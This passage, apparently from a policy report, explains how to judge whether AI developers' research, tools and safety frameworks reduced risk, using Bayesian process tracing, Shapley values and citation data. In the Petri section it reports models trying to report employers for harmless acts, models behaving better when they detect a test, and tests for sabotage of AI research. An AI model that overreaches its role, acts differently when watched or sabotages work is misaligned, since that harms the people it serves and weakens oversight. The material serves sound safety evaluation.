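Bayes' rule makes the same reasoning explicit with probabilities. *Bayesian Answers*, a chapter of *Integrated Inferences*, lists three things to consider: background knowledge about the claim, how consistent the evidence is with it, and how unique the evidence is to it. To apply them, an evaluator chooses a starting probability for the claim, called a prior, then judges how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

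Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking it equally likely that A's policy did or did not lead B to adopt one, so the prior is 0.5. The evaluator then finds that B's text cites A's policy, and judges that B would include such a citation with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The new probability is

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

In 1,000 hypothetical cases like this one, the claim is true in 500, and 300 of those have a citation. It is false in the other 500, and 100 of those have a citation. So the claim is true in 300 of the 400 cases with a citation, or 75 percent.

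B then gives the evaluator access to its files. If A's policy led to B's, the evaluator would expect to find a record of B's staff discussing A's policy, but there is none. The evaluator estimates that the probability of finding no record is 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. The record is therefore missing in 15 of the 300 remaining cases where the claim is true and in 60 of the 100 where it is false. The claim is true in 15 of the 75 cases with no record, so its probability falls from 0.75 to 0.2.

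The missing record outweighs the citation because the evaluator was so sure the record would exist if A's claim were true. Finding the record would have helped the claim much less than its absence hurt it, raising the probability only from 0.75 to about 0.88, since B's staff might well discuss a competitor's policy without following it. This asymmetry makes the record a hoop test. The table gives illustrative probabilities for each of the four tests, starting from 50 percent each time.

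| Test | Evidence | Chance of finding it if A led B | Chance of finding it if not | Probability if found | Probability if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | B's text cites A's policy | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| Hoop | B's files contain a discussion of A's policy | 95% | 40% | 70% | 8% |
| Smoking gun | An email from B's chief executive gives A's policy as the reason | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
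| Doubly decisive | Complete minutes give A's policy as the reason | 95% | 1% | 99% | 5% |

The calculation can go wrong if an evaluator counts the same evidence twice. Suppose B's press release repeats the citation from its policy. The repeated citation adds no new information, but an evaluator who treats it as separate evidence of the same strength would raise their estimate from 75 to 90 percent.

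A result of 20 percent means the evaluator is 20 percent confident that A's policy led to B's at all, not that A deserves a fifth of the credit for B's policy. Ton and colleagues note that updating confidence in a causal claim does not generally reveal the size of the effect.

### Credit for arriving early

To judge the size of an effect, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. For research, the most likely alternative is often that someone else would have made the same discovery later.

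Suppose a developer publishes a method that prevents 4 units of harm a year for ten years, until new kinds of models make it obsolete. The method's lifetime value is 40 units. If others would have found it 18 months later, the developer's credit is only 1.5 × 4 = 6 units, because the other 34 units of harm would have been prevented anyway.

This assumes that the later version would have been as good and as widely used. If it had prevented only 3 units of harm a year, it would have prevented 8.5 × 3 = 25.5 units in total, and the developer's credit would rise to 40 − 25.5 = 14.5. The credit also rises if nobody else might have found the method in those ten years. If the chance of that was 10 percent, with a 90 percent chance of the 18-month delay, the expected credit is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 40 = 9.4 units, over 50 percent more than the original 6.

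The 18-month delay is a guess, but an evaluator can look for evidence about it. It is probably too long if two other teams had similar drafts when the paper came out, and it may be too short if the idea had been available for years without anyone trying it. When the method arrives also matters, because one that arrives just before companies release a dangerous generation of models may do most of its good in those first months.

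The same calculation applies to policies. In the earlier example, where a government order would have forced B to publish in December, A's credit is whatever safety B's framework added between September and December.

### Dividing credit for a joint success

Comparing the world with and without one developer can give no one credit for a joint success, as with the testing rule that either of two developers could have secured alone. Suppose a standard worth 90 units takes effect if at least two of three developers back it, and all three do. The standard would still take effect if any one of them withdrew, so each gets zero credit.

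The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this result. It credits each developer with the value it adds when the developers join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Here the second developer to join always brings the standard into force and gets the whole 90, while the others add nothing. There are six possible orders, and each developer comes second in two of them, so each gets 2/6 × 90 = 30, and the three shares add up to 90.

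| What the standard needs | Value lost if A alone withdraws | Shapley value of A | Of B | Of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of the three | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| All three | 90 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A and at least one other | 90 | 60 | 15 | 15 |

The last row might describe a standard that only A had the expertise to write. The method gives A more credit than the others, as it should. But A's share is the same in the first two rows, even though A's withdrawal would do no harm in one case and would make the standard fail in the other. The Shapley value is therefore a poor guide to what anyone should do next. If A and B already back the standard, a funder who pays C 30 units to join wastes the money, unless there's a real chance that A or B will drop out.

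The shares also depend on who counts as a participant. If the standard also needed a government official's approval and we counted the official, the same method would give 45 units to the official and 15 to each developer. Each developer's credit would be halved even though it had done nothing differently.

Ton and colleagues faced the same problem with CDC, the British government's development finance institution, which often invests alongside partners. They say each partner should claim part of the resulting investment, but there may be no objective, uncontested way to decide how much. The Shapley value is a consistent rule for sharing credit, but it doesn't settle that dispute, because people who find its assumptions unfair can reasonably choose another rule.

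### Compared with what?

All of these calculations depend on a baseline, the imagined world that the evaluator compares with the real one. The evaluator could reasonably imagine that the developer did not do this work or that the developer did not exist, and these two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose a developer's safety research prevents 10 units of harm, but its commercial products push rivals to release their models sooner and test them less, which causes 15 units of harm. The developer's contribution is +10 compared with a world in which it sold the same products but skipped the research, and −5 (10 − 15) compared with a world in which it never existed.

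The case for the narrower baseline is that it matches most decisions. A manager deciding whether to fund a safety team, or an official deciding whether to adopt the standard it wrote, can't choose whether the company exists. There is also better evidence about a single project, including drafts, dates and witnesses. An evaluator who removes the whole company has to guess where its staff, investors and customers would have gone. If they had gone to its competitors, the company may have added only 3 units of harm through competition. Its researchers might also have prevented 4 of the 10 units while working elsewhere. The result would then be 10 − 4 − 3 = +3, so two guesses that nobody can check would change the verdict from negative to positive.

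The broader baseline fits the claims that developers most want people to believe. A company may argue that the world is safer because a careful developer is among the leaders. That is a claim about the company's existence, so its effect on competition has to count. The broader baseline also suits safety work that relies on the company's market position. Rivals may copy a developer's policy because that developer is a serious competitor. An evaluator who credits the developer with this influence should also count any harm it did in becoming a serious competitor.

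The narrower baseline is usually the right one for judging a single paper or standard. A claim that the company as a whole makes AI safer requires the broader baseline, however uncertain the answer. It is a mistake to calculate with the narrower baseline and then draw a conclusion about the whole company. Someone deciding whether to take a job there needs a third comparison, between the company with them and the company without them.

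### Judged likelihoods and closed files

The example of A and B used assumed likelihoods. In a real case, nobody knows how often companies cite policies that influenced them, so the evaluator has to estimate the likelihoods, and small differences in judgment can change the conclusion. If B's staff made most decisions in conversation, the internal record might be missing with probability 0.3 even if A's claim is true. The final probability that the claim is true would then be 60 percent instead of 20. The prior matters as well. With the original likelihoods, an evaluator who starts at 20 percent ends at about 6 percent, and one who starts at 80 percent ends at 50.

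Fairfield and Charman, in *Formal Bayesian process tracing*, argue that understanding the mathematics can discipline an evaluator's reasoning even in an ordinary written account. That seems right, since a critic can dispute a stated 0.05 more easily than the phrase "we would have expected a record". But numbers can also make a guess look like a measurement. *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, a MandE NEWS review, recommends the approach but warns that readers who can't follow it must trust the evaluator's judgment, which the method was supposed to avoid. It would help if several evaluators separately wrote down their likelihoods before opening the files, then published the range.

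Access to documents is probably the harder problem. A can open its own files, but the best evidence about why B acted is in B's files. If B refuses to open them, the evaluator will see no record whether or not A's claim is true, so the probability stays at 75 percent. An evaluator who treats the refusal as if the files had been searched and no record found would wrongly lower it to 20 percent. The outside assessors whom OpenAI agreed to admit in late 2026 don't solve this, because they work inside OpenAI and not inside the companies it may have influenced.

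Partial access to a developer's documents can be worse than none. A developer that chooses what to release will release the email in which a rival praises its policy and withhold the one in which the rival's staff say they had already written their own. An evaluator who sees only the chosen documents should ask how likely the developer was to find flattering evidence even if its claim were false. A large company with thousands of emails would very likely find some.

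## Has a developer's shared research made AI safer?

Published research is easier to trace than most intangible contributions. A paper has a date, other researchers cite it, and people who use a tool often say so. An evaluator can trace some of the research's influence without asking the developer's competitors for internal records.

Evaluators of medical research have done this for decades. In the 1990s Martin Buxton and Stephen Hanney of Brunel University in London developed the Payback Framework to assess how health research benefits the public that pays for it. The framework has five categories of benefit: new knowledge, benefits to later research (such as trained staff), better-informed policies and products, better health, and wider economic gains. It also has a logic model, which runs from the choice of a topic, through publication, use by policymakers and adoption by doctors, to changes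 in patients' health.

Shared safety research can make AI safer in four stages: the developer publishes the work, others can reproduce it, someone outside the company adopts it, and the risk of harm falls. The second stage is sometimes skipped, because a rival can adopt a method that nobody has checked.

The Payback category of economic benefits fits AI badly. It counts sales of a drug that came from medical research as a benefit, but when safety research helps a developer sell a more powerful model, the extra power may create new risks, so an evaluator can't simply add those sales to the benefits.

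### Papers and citations

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, counted nine developers' technical safety papers in its July 2026 index.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
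| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the original list, which ran to July 2025, for his website AI Lab Watch. The institute's staff extended it to 31 May 2026 and added five companies. A paper qualifies if it could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). The list includes work on interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. It excludes research on capabilities, papers on hallucination (a model's invention of false facts), and model cards, the documents that describe a model at release.

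Because of these exclusions, the totals omit some work that could make AI safer. A paper on how to stop a medical chatbot from inventing drug doses wouldn't count, though it might prevent deaths. DeepSeek scores zero, but the institute notes that the company releases its models openly, along with copies saved partway through training, which outside researchers can study.

Safety papers are also unusually hard to define, because anyone compiling a list of them has to decide which blog posts count as papers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted only to AI safety, and that much of the newest work appears as preprints and blog posts. To assemble 1,780 safety papers, they had to search the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers as well as an existing collection.

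The 2024 count of company safety papers mentioned earlier came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It sorted Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI papers from January 2022 to July 2024 by approach. The think tank found few or no papers on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour, and it didn't expect companies to become much more interested. By 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI staff were mentoring outside researchers on topics that included model organisms. A gap in companies' past papers is therefore weak evidence about what they will work on next.

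Citations show that other researchers have at least noticed the work. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. With the help of a language model, they classed 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. They divided each paper and its citations among institutions in proportion to their share of its authors, so a company with two of a paper's four authors was credited with half.

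Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI research, company papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. OpenAI averaged 278 citations per paper, from the equivalent of only 64 papers.

Those averages depend heavily on a few papers. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that their data seem to omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters. They also did not search Meta's website for papers their main database had missed. Researchers may also cite a safety paper to criticise it or to build a more capable model.

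The study's most useful finding may be how little companies publish on areas where deployed systems could do serious harm. Only about 4 percent of company papers, and 6 percent of university papers, dealt with such areas, which include persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. Companies published the equivalent of 9 papers on medical uses and 6 on behavioural risks such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they will have missed some.

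### Reasons to share and to withhold

In simple economic terms, developers should be more willing to share safety research than capability research. If one company's chatbot can't solve a customer's problem, a competitor can win the customer by showing that its own can. But if the chatbot does something alarming, serious failures are too rare for the competitor to prove that its product is safer, so the customer may lose confidence in AI generally. Helping a rival avoid such failures then protects every developer's sales.

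The argument is weaker for safety research that customers notice. A method that stops a chatbot from refusing harmless requests is a selling point, so its owner has commercial reasons to keep it secret. Strauss and colleagues add that detailed records of how people use a product may reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, which could expose the company to lawsuits. Companies keep other work private for better reasons, such as to avoid showing attackers how a safeguard works.

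Developers can also share research with each other without publishing it. Felstead describes a voluntary information-sharing arrangement within the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Few details are public, so outsiders can't judge how useful it has been.

### Can anyone repeat the work?

A published result is more useful if others can check it. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 94 percent of harmful requests, and a rival's model refuses 90 percent of a different set. The rival can't tell whether the developer's method is better or its requests were easier to recognise as harmful. To find out, it needs the requests, the rules for deciding what counts as a refusal, and the exact version of the model.

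*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers routinely withhold such materials. (NeurIPS is one of the largest machine learning conferences.) The paper describes five kinds of safety claim and what is typically missing from each.

| Example of a claim | What a checker needs | What is typically missing |
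|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94 percent of harmful prompts | Prompts, judging and scoring rules, model version | Prompts, instructions to the raters |
| Safety training cut toxic answers by 80 percent | Training settings, the original model, the full test procedure | Most of the training and test procedure |
| Outside testers found no significant help with weapons | Test protocol, the threshold and the reason for it | Protocol, reason for the threshold |
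| The model refuses 99 percent of attempts to get round its safeguards | The attempts, the scoring rules | Both |
| The model poses little risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, qualifications of the raters | A clear method, any independent access |

They call the pattern an "evidential inversion". Researchers can usually rerun a test of whether a model recognises pictures, where little is at stake, but not a test of whether it would help someone build a weapon. Their table lists typical gaps but doesn't count how often each occurs. They cite Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, as an example. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies did their own evaluations. But parts of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the main safety tests.

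Their remedy has three levels. By default, researchers would publish everything needed to rerun a test. Where publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the materials instead. Researchers who could not allow even that could describe their result but not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. This last rule is the most valuable part of the proposal because it lets a company keep information secret but stops it from basing public conclusions on that information.

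A conference can enforce such rules only on the papers it receives. As Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh observe, much safety work never goes through peer review, and a developer that disliked the requirements could post its claim on its own website.

### Petri, an auditing tool

Petri is a free, open-source tool from Anthropic that uses AI models to test other AI models. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. In one example, an AI system at a hospital learns from a memo that managers will shut down any system that keeps recommending expensive treatments. An "auditor" model invents the files and software, plays the part of the hospital's staff, and talks to the model under test. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A "judge" model then scores the transcript on 36 qualities, such as whether the tested model deceived anyone.

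Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which announced the tool's release on 6 October, describes a trial on 14 models with 111 such situations. Five models each took a turn as auditor, and the same five judged every conversation, giving 555 conversations and 2,775 scores per tested model. In the trial, models given wide powers sometimes tried to report their supposed employers for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the sea.

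Petri's best-documented outside user is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI used a pre-release version of Petri to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic announced the third version in 2026, it said that AISI had made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. This is real uptake, because a body with its own expertise chose the tool for a serious purpose. However, the account comes from Anthropic, which made the tool, and the announcement names no other outside user. Anthropic has also used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, which may well have made those models safer but doesn't count as uptake by others.

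AISI also deserves some of the credit for Petri, since Anthropic built it on Inspect, AISI's own testing software. AISI was able to write Inspect, so it could probably have written something like Petri eventually. If that would have taken another year, Anthropic's contribution to AISI's work is a year of earlier testing, plus whatever Petri does better than the tool AISI would have written.

Two organisations using Petri could reach different conclusions about the same model because they set the tool up differently. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave Petri's auditor extra material. Adding a codebase sometimes made the auditor bring out less of the behaviour being tested for, and adding transcripts of the tested model's past behaviour gave no convincing benefit. Models can also behave better when a scenario contains signs that it is a test. The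 third version of Petri has an add-on that makes the tests more realistic by using a model's actual instructions and software.

Competitors have reason to distrust a test that Anthropic controls, and the original trial found slight evidence that some judge models favoured models from their own company. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported in May that an independent nonprofit had taken over the tool's development. Anthropic said it wanted other companies to see the results as neutral. If a rival developer adopted Petri, that would be good evidence that the handover had achieved this. Showing that Petri had lowered risk would require more evidence, for example that a rival had used it to find a dangerous flaw in a model and had fixed the flaw before release.

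### The joint evaluation of August 2025

Petri's auditors were used earlier in a cross-testing exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2025 each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. Both switched off some of the safeguards around their models to see how the models themselves behaved. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test for invented facts, whereas its own o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, but that o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models. Each company therefore reported some results that favoured its competitor, which it had little reason to invent.

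In Anthropic's trial of Petri that autumn, OpenAI's newer model GPT-5 cooperated with misuse far less than GPT-4o had. The published findings from the exercise cannot have caused this improvement, because OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, almost three weeks before the companies published them. Findings passed on privately might have helped, though probably not much, since training a large model takes months.

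The exercise more clearly helped other researchers run the same tests. Anthropic says that anyone can approximately recreate its half of the results with Petri and the 111 published situations. Outsiders can now compare two competitors' public models in this way without an agreement between the companies, although they normally have to test the models with all the safeguards switched on.

### Support for outside researchers

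A developer can also share research by helping other people to do it. Petri itself came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, which pays outside researchers and gives them mentors for four months. The Future of Life Institute's index lists what the largest developers offered by mid-2026:

| Developer | Mentoring | Money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own fellowship, and mentors for MATS, a training programme for safety researchers | Usually $1,000 of free model use per project | Deeper access only for a few partners that test models before release |
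| OpenAI | Mentors for MATS | $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by AISI; up to $1,000 of free model use | Deeper access for trusted outside assessors |
| Google DeepMind | Mentors for MATS | A research fund of $5 million to $15 million a year | Possible for researchers whom the fund supports |
| Meta | None found | None found | Early access for outside evaluators of one model, Muse Spark |

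The institute found no mentoring or grants at the other five companies. Four of them (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) release some models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. With the weights, a researcher can look inside the model, retrain it, and keep using it after the company stops offering it. For some studies, this access is more useful than $1,000 of credit for a model that the researcher can only send questions to. But anyone can also use the weights to remove the model's safeguards.

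The value of a grant depends on what the researcher would have done without it. If a developer funds ten people and eight would have found other money for the same work, the developer has added two researchers. If it later hires three of the ten to work on its products, it may have reduced the number of independent safety researchers. An evaluator should therefore ask how many people the developer funded and where they work now.

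Money and access can also affect what outsiders are willing to say. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships with AI companies typically require the company's approval to publish. OpenAI's gift to a fund created by a government institute looks better in this respect, provided OpenAI doesn't choose the projects.

### When safety research makes models more capable

Even research that others reproduce and use may not reduce risk, because safety methods can also make AI systems more powerful. This is known as capability spillover, and the standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down.

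The method has three steps. People compare pairs of answers from a model and say which they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)),

so a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance that A is preferred, and a lead of two points means 88 percent. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model to produce answers with higher scores.

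People prefer polite and harmless answers, but they also prefer useful ones. In its 2022 paper, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. Later that year, the company launched ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF. Strauss and colleagues say that such applied alignment research helped make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent.

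A method can make each conversation safer and still increase total harm. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a month and gives a harmful answer in 10 of every 10,000, or 1,000 a month. RLHF cuts the rate to 4 in 10,000 but makes the chatbot so much more useful that it has three million conversations a month, and harmful answers rise to 1,200. But if the two million extra conversations would otherwise have taken place on a rival's chatbot with the old rate, the two chatbots would have given 3,000 harmful answers without RLHF, so the method prevented 1,800.

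The disagreement about RLHF is largely about what would have happened without it. Critics say it brought forward a commercial race that nobody was ready for. Paul Christiano, who helped develop it, argued in 2023 that researchers needed a basic method before they could work on harder problems, and that holding it back would have let potential progress build up until someone else released it suddenly. Models were already improving quickly and simpler training methods gave some of the same benefit, so RLHF probably did more to hasten useful chatbots than to make them possible, though nobody can say how many months sooner they arrived because of it.

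### Safety scores that rise with capability

A better safety score may not mean better safety research, both because of spillover and because the score may rise whenever models become more capable, whatever the safety team does. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often safety scores rise with capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score was the first principal component of the results, which is the weighted combination that captures the most variation between models (here, about 71 percent).

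They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test. The correlation is 100 percent if the two rankings are identical and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other. If four models rank A, B, C, D on capability and A, B, D, C on a safety test, the correlation is 80 percent. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low. On average, the correlation between two capability tests was 67.5 percent.

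| Test | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress in supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common falsehoods | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Absence of discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
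| Sycophancy | Resistance to agreeing with the user | −66.8% |

On the first four tests, a company could have reported progress on safety just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such general improvement as an advance in safety. On the last two tests, more capable models tended to do worse, so a developer that improved its score had probably done something specific to achieve it.

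An improvement on a safety test can still be valuable when scores correlate highly with capability, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods misleads fewer people, whatever the cause. The correlation matters for credit, since the safety team contributed little to an improvement that would have arrived with the next larger model anyway. A high correlation also doesn't show that a particular safety method has failed. If a developer trains two otherwise identical models, one with the method and one without, a test that tracks capability can still reveal a real difference between them. Ren and colleagues accept this for the Brier score, a measure of how accurate a model's stated confidence is. It had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy across chat models, but they say it can still be useful for comparing methods on a single model.

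The figures describe models from 2024 and may not hold for current ones, but the approach has lasted better. In 2025 Ren and others released MASK, a test that records a model's answer under neutral conditions and then pressures the model to say something else. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were no more honest under pressure, which suggests that a test can measure honesty separately from accuracy.

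The problem extends well beyond company research. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on AI and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, and 94 percent of them relied on automated metrics. Only 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78 percent of papers on AI ethics.

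### Evidence from real use

For most shared safety research, the evidence shows only that others adopted the work or that models scored better on a test. To show that risk had fallen, an evaluator would need to know what happened to people who used the products.

If companies adopt a published method at different times, comparing them could show whether it reduced harm. Suppose one company adopts the method in March, and confirmed cases of misuse fall from 40 to 22 per million conversations over the next six months. At a similar company that hasn't adopted it, they fall from 38 to 34. If misuse at the first company would otherwise have fallen by the same amount as at the second, the method prevented about 14 cases per million conversations (18 − 4). This estimate would be wrong if the first company also made another change in March that affected misuse, but it would still be better evidence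 about harm than citation counts.

Developers already hold much of the data for such a comparison in their usage records, which outsiders don't have. Strauss and colleagues propose graded access, in which approved academics would get limited, privacy-protected samples, accredited auditors would see more, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies would need some legal protection in return, because the records that show a safeguard working also include its every failure.

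## Has a developer changed the rules others follow?

Some safety rules that AI developers wrote for themselves have spread to competitors, and a few have helped to shape laws. A company may adopt a rival's research because it is useful, but adopting a rival's safety rule usually means giving something up, such as an early release date.

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how norms spread among governments in three stages, which they called the norm life cycle. In the first stage, emergence, a few committed people or organisations try to persuade others to accept a new standard. If enough governments agree, others join in a cascade, largely because they care about their reputation. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it, as most governments have with women's right to vote. In one of their examples,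 the campaign against landmines, about 60 governments, roughly a third of the world's total, supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed one that December.

The theory suggests caution about late adopters, because a company that joins to protect its reputation needs to look as if it follows the norm, which may be much easier than following it.

An evaluator can observe four separate things about a developer's rule: whether other companies copy it, whether their versions are strong, whether they obey them, and whether risk falls. Suppose 20 companies promise to test new models for the ability to help make a pathogen. Twelve publish a rule, but only six of those rules require the company to delay a release when a model fails the test. When a model fails at each of those six companies, four delay the release, but only one of the delays reduces risk, because the other three models would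 not have helped an attacker. These figures, and those in the later worked examples, are illustrative.

### From one company's policy to state law

Safety frameworks are the best-documented case. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other companies and governments followed. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic also promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready, but weakened that promise in 2026.

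| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| October 2023 | Six companies publish safety policies at the British government's request |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; days later, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promise to publish frameworks |
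| February 2025 | The deadline for the Seoul promise |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes a Code of Practice that requires signatories to have a framework |
| September 2025 | California enacts a law, known as SB 53, that requires large developers to publish frameworks |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a similar law |
| By November 2026 | Illinois adopts a similar law |

Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the new rules, gives effective dates of January 2026 for California's law and January 2027 for New York's. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. In November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would also make companies publish frameworks, but it had not yet published a draft law when Piper Alderman wrote *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

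California's law lets companies decide most of what their frameworks contain. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. A company's framework can therefore become a legal obligation even if it promises little. The report says the law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

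### Did Anthropic's example matter?

The order of events fits the claim that Anthropic led and others followed. OpenAI's framework appeared three months after Anthropic's and has the same basic structure, in which a model that reaches a given level of danger needs stronger safeguards. The dates pass what process tracing calls a hoop test, which a claim must pass to remain plausible but which does little to prove it.

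It is also plausible that one company's commitments would influence the rules for others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that a specific commitment by one company weakens other companies' argument that such commitments are impractical. An official who wanted every company to have a framework could cite a competitor that already had one.

Government pressure could explain much of the same sequence. The British government had asked the leading companies for their safety policies before the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit opened. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, days before the Seoul deadline that governments had set. If those three had only been imitating Anthropic, they would be unlikely to have all finished so close to that date.

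Staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was part of the Alignment Research Center in 2023, helped develop the concept of a responsible scaling policy before Anthropic published its own, and Anthropic thanked them when it did. The same group had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, so both companies already knew its thinking. Without Anthropic, METR might have persuaded another developer to adopt such a policy first.

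Finally, people move between AI organizations. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and so had Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. Two similar policies may therefore have grown out of the same earlier conversations. People also move between developers and those who advise on the laws. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Dean Ball, who both worked on the Carnegie report, have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI respectively.

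These explanations can all be partly true. Anthropic probably influenced the form and timing of the earliest frameworks, while governments did more to bring in the later ones. If the Seoul deadline would have produced the same frameworks without Anthropic, the company deserves credit only for their arriving earlier, by at most the 17 months from September 2023 to February 2025. But Anthropic's policy may also have shaped what governments asked for in Seoul, and it would then deserve more credit. The best evidence would be OpenAI's drafts from the summer of 2023 and the negotiators' notes from Seoul, but neither is public.

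### The "race to the top"

When Anthropic published its policy, it said it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. The argument is that to influence its rivals, a developer has to build competitive models and show that a precaution is compatible with commercial success. Customers, recruits and officials can then ask the other companies why they don't take the same precaution.

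Suppose a serious safety testing programme costs $10 million a year, and customers who bring in $15 million of annual profit will buy only from companies that have one. Once developer A starts testing, developer B loses $15 million a year until it does the same, so B has a selfish reason to spend the $10 million. This works only if customers can tell a serious programme from a $1 million imitation. If they can't, B can win them back with the imitation.

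Critics also object that a careful company speeds up the race by joining it. In a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams compete to build a powerful AI system and can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Adding another team can increase the danger, because each then has more reason to cut corners. The model doesn't include a team whose example makes the others safer, which is the effect Anthropic hopes for. The disagreement is about which effect is larger, and settling it requires a comparison with the broader baseline, a world in which Anthropic doesn't exist.

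The same competition can also lower standards. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, several companies measure the risk from their own models relative to what competitors have already released. This is reasonable in a single case, since a second model with the same dangerous skill may add little risk. But if one company releases a dangerous model, the others can cite it to justify releasing their own, and each release makes the next one easier to justify.

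By 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. He thereby conceded that a race to the top will not reach every company. But the race may still have helped by making it easier for legislators to require practices that several large companies had already accepted.

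### What the frameworks promise

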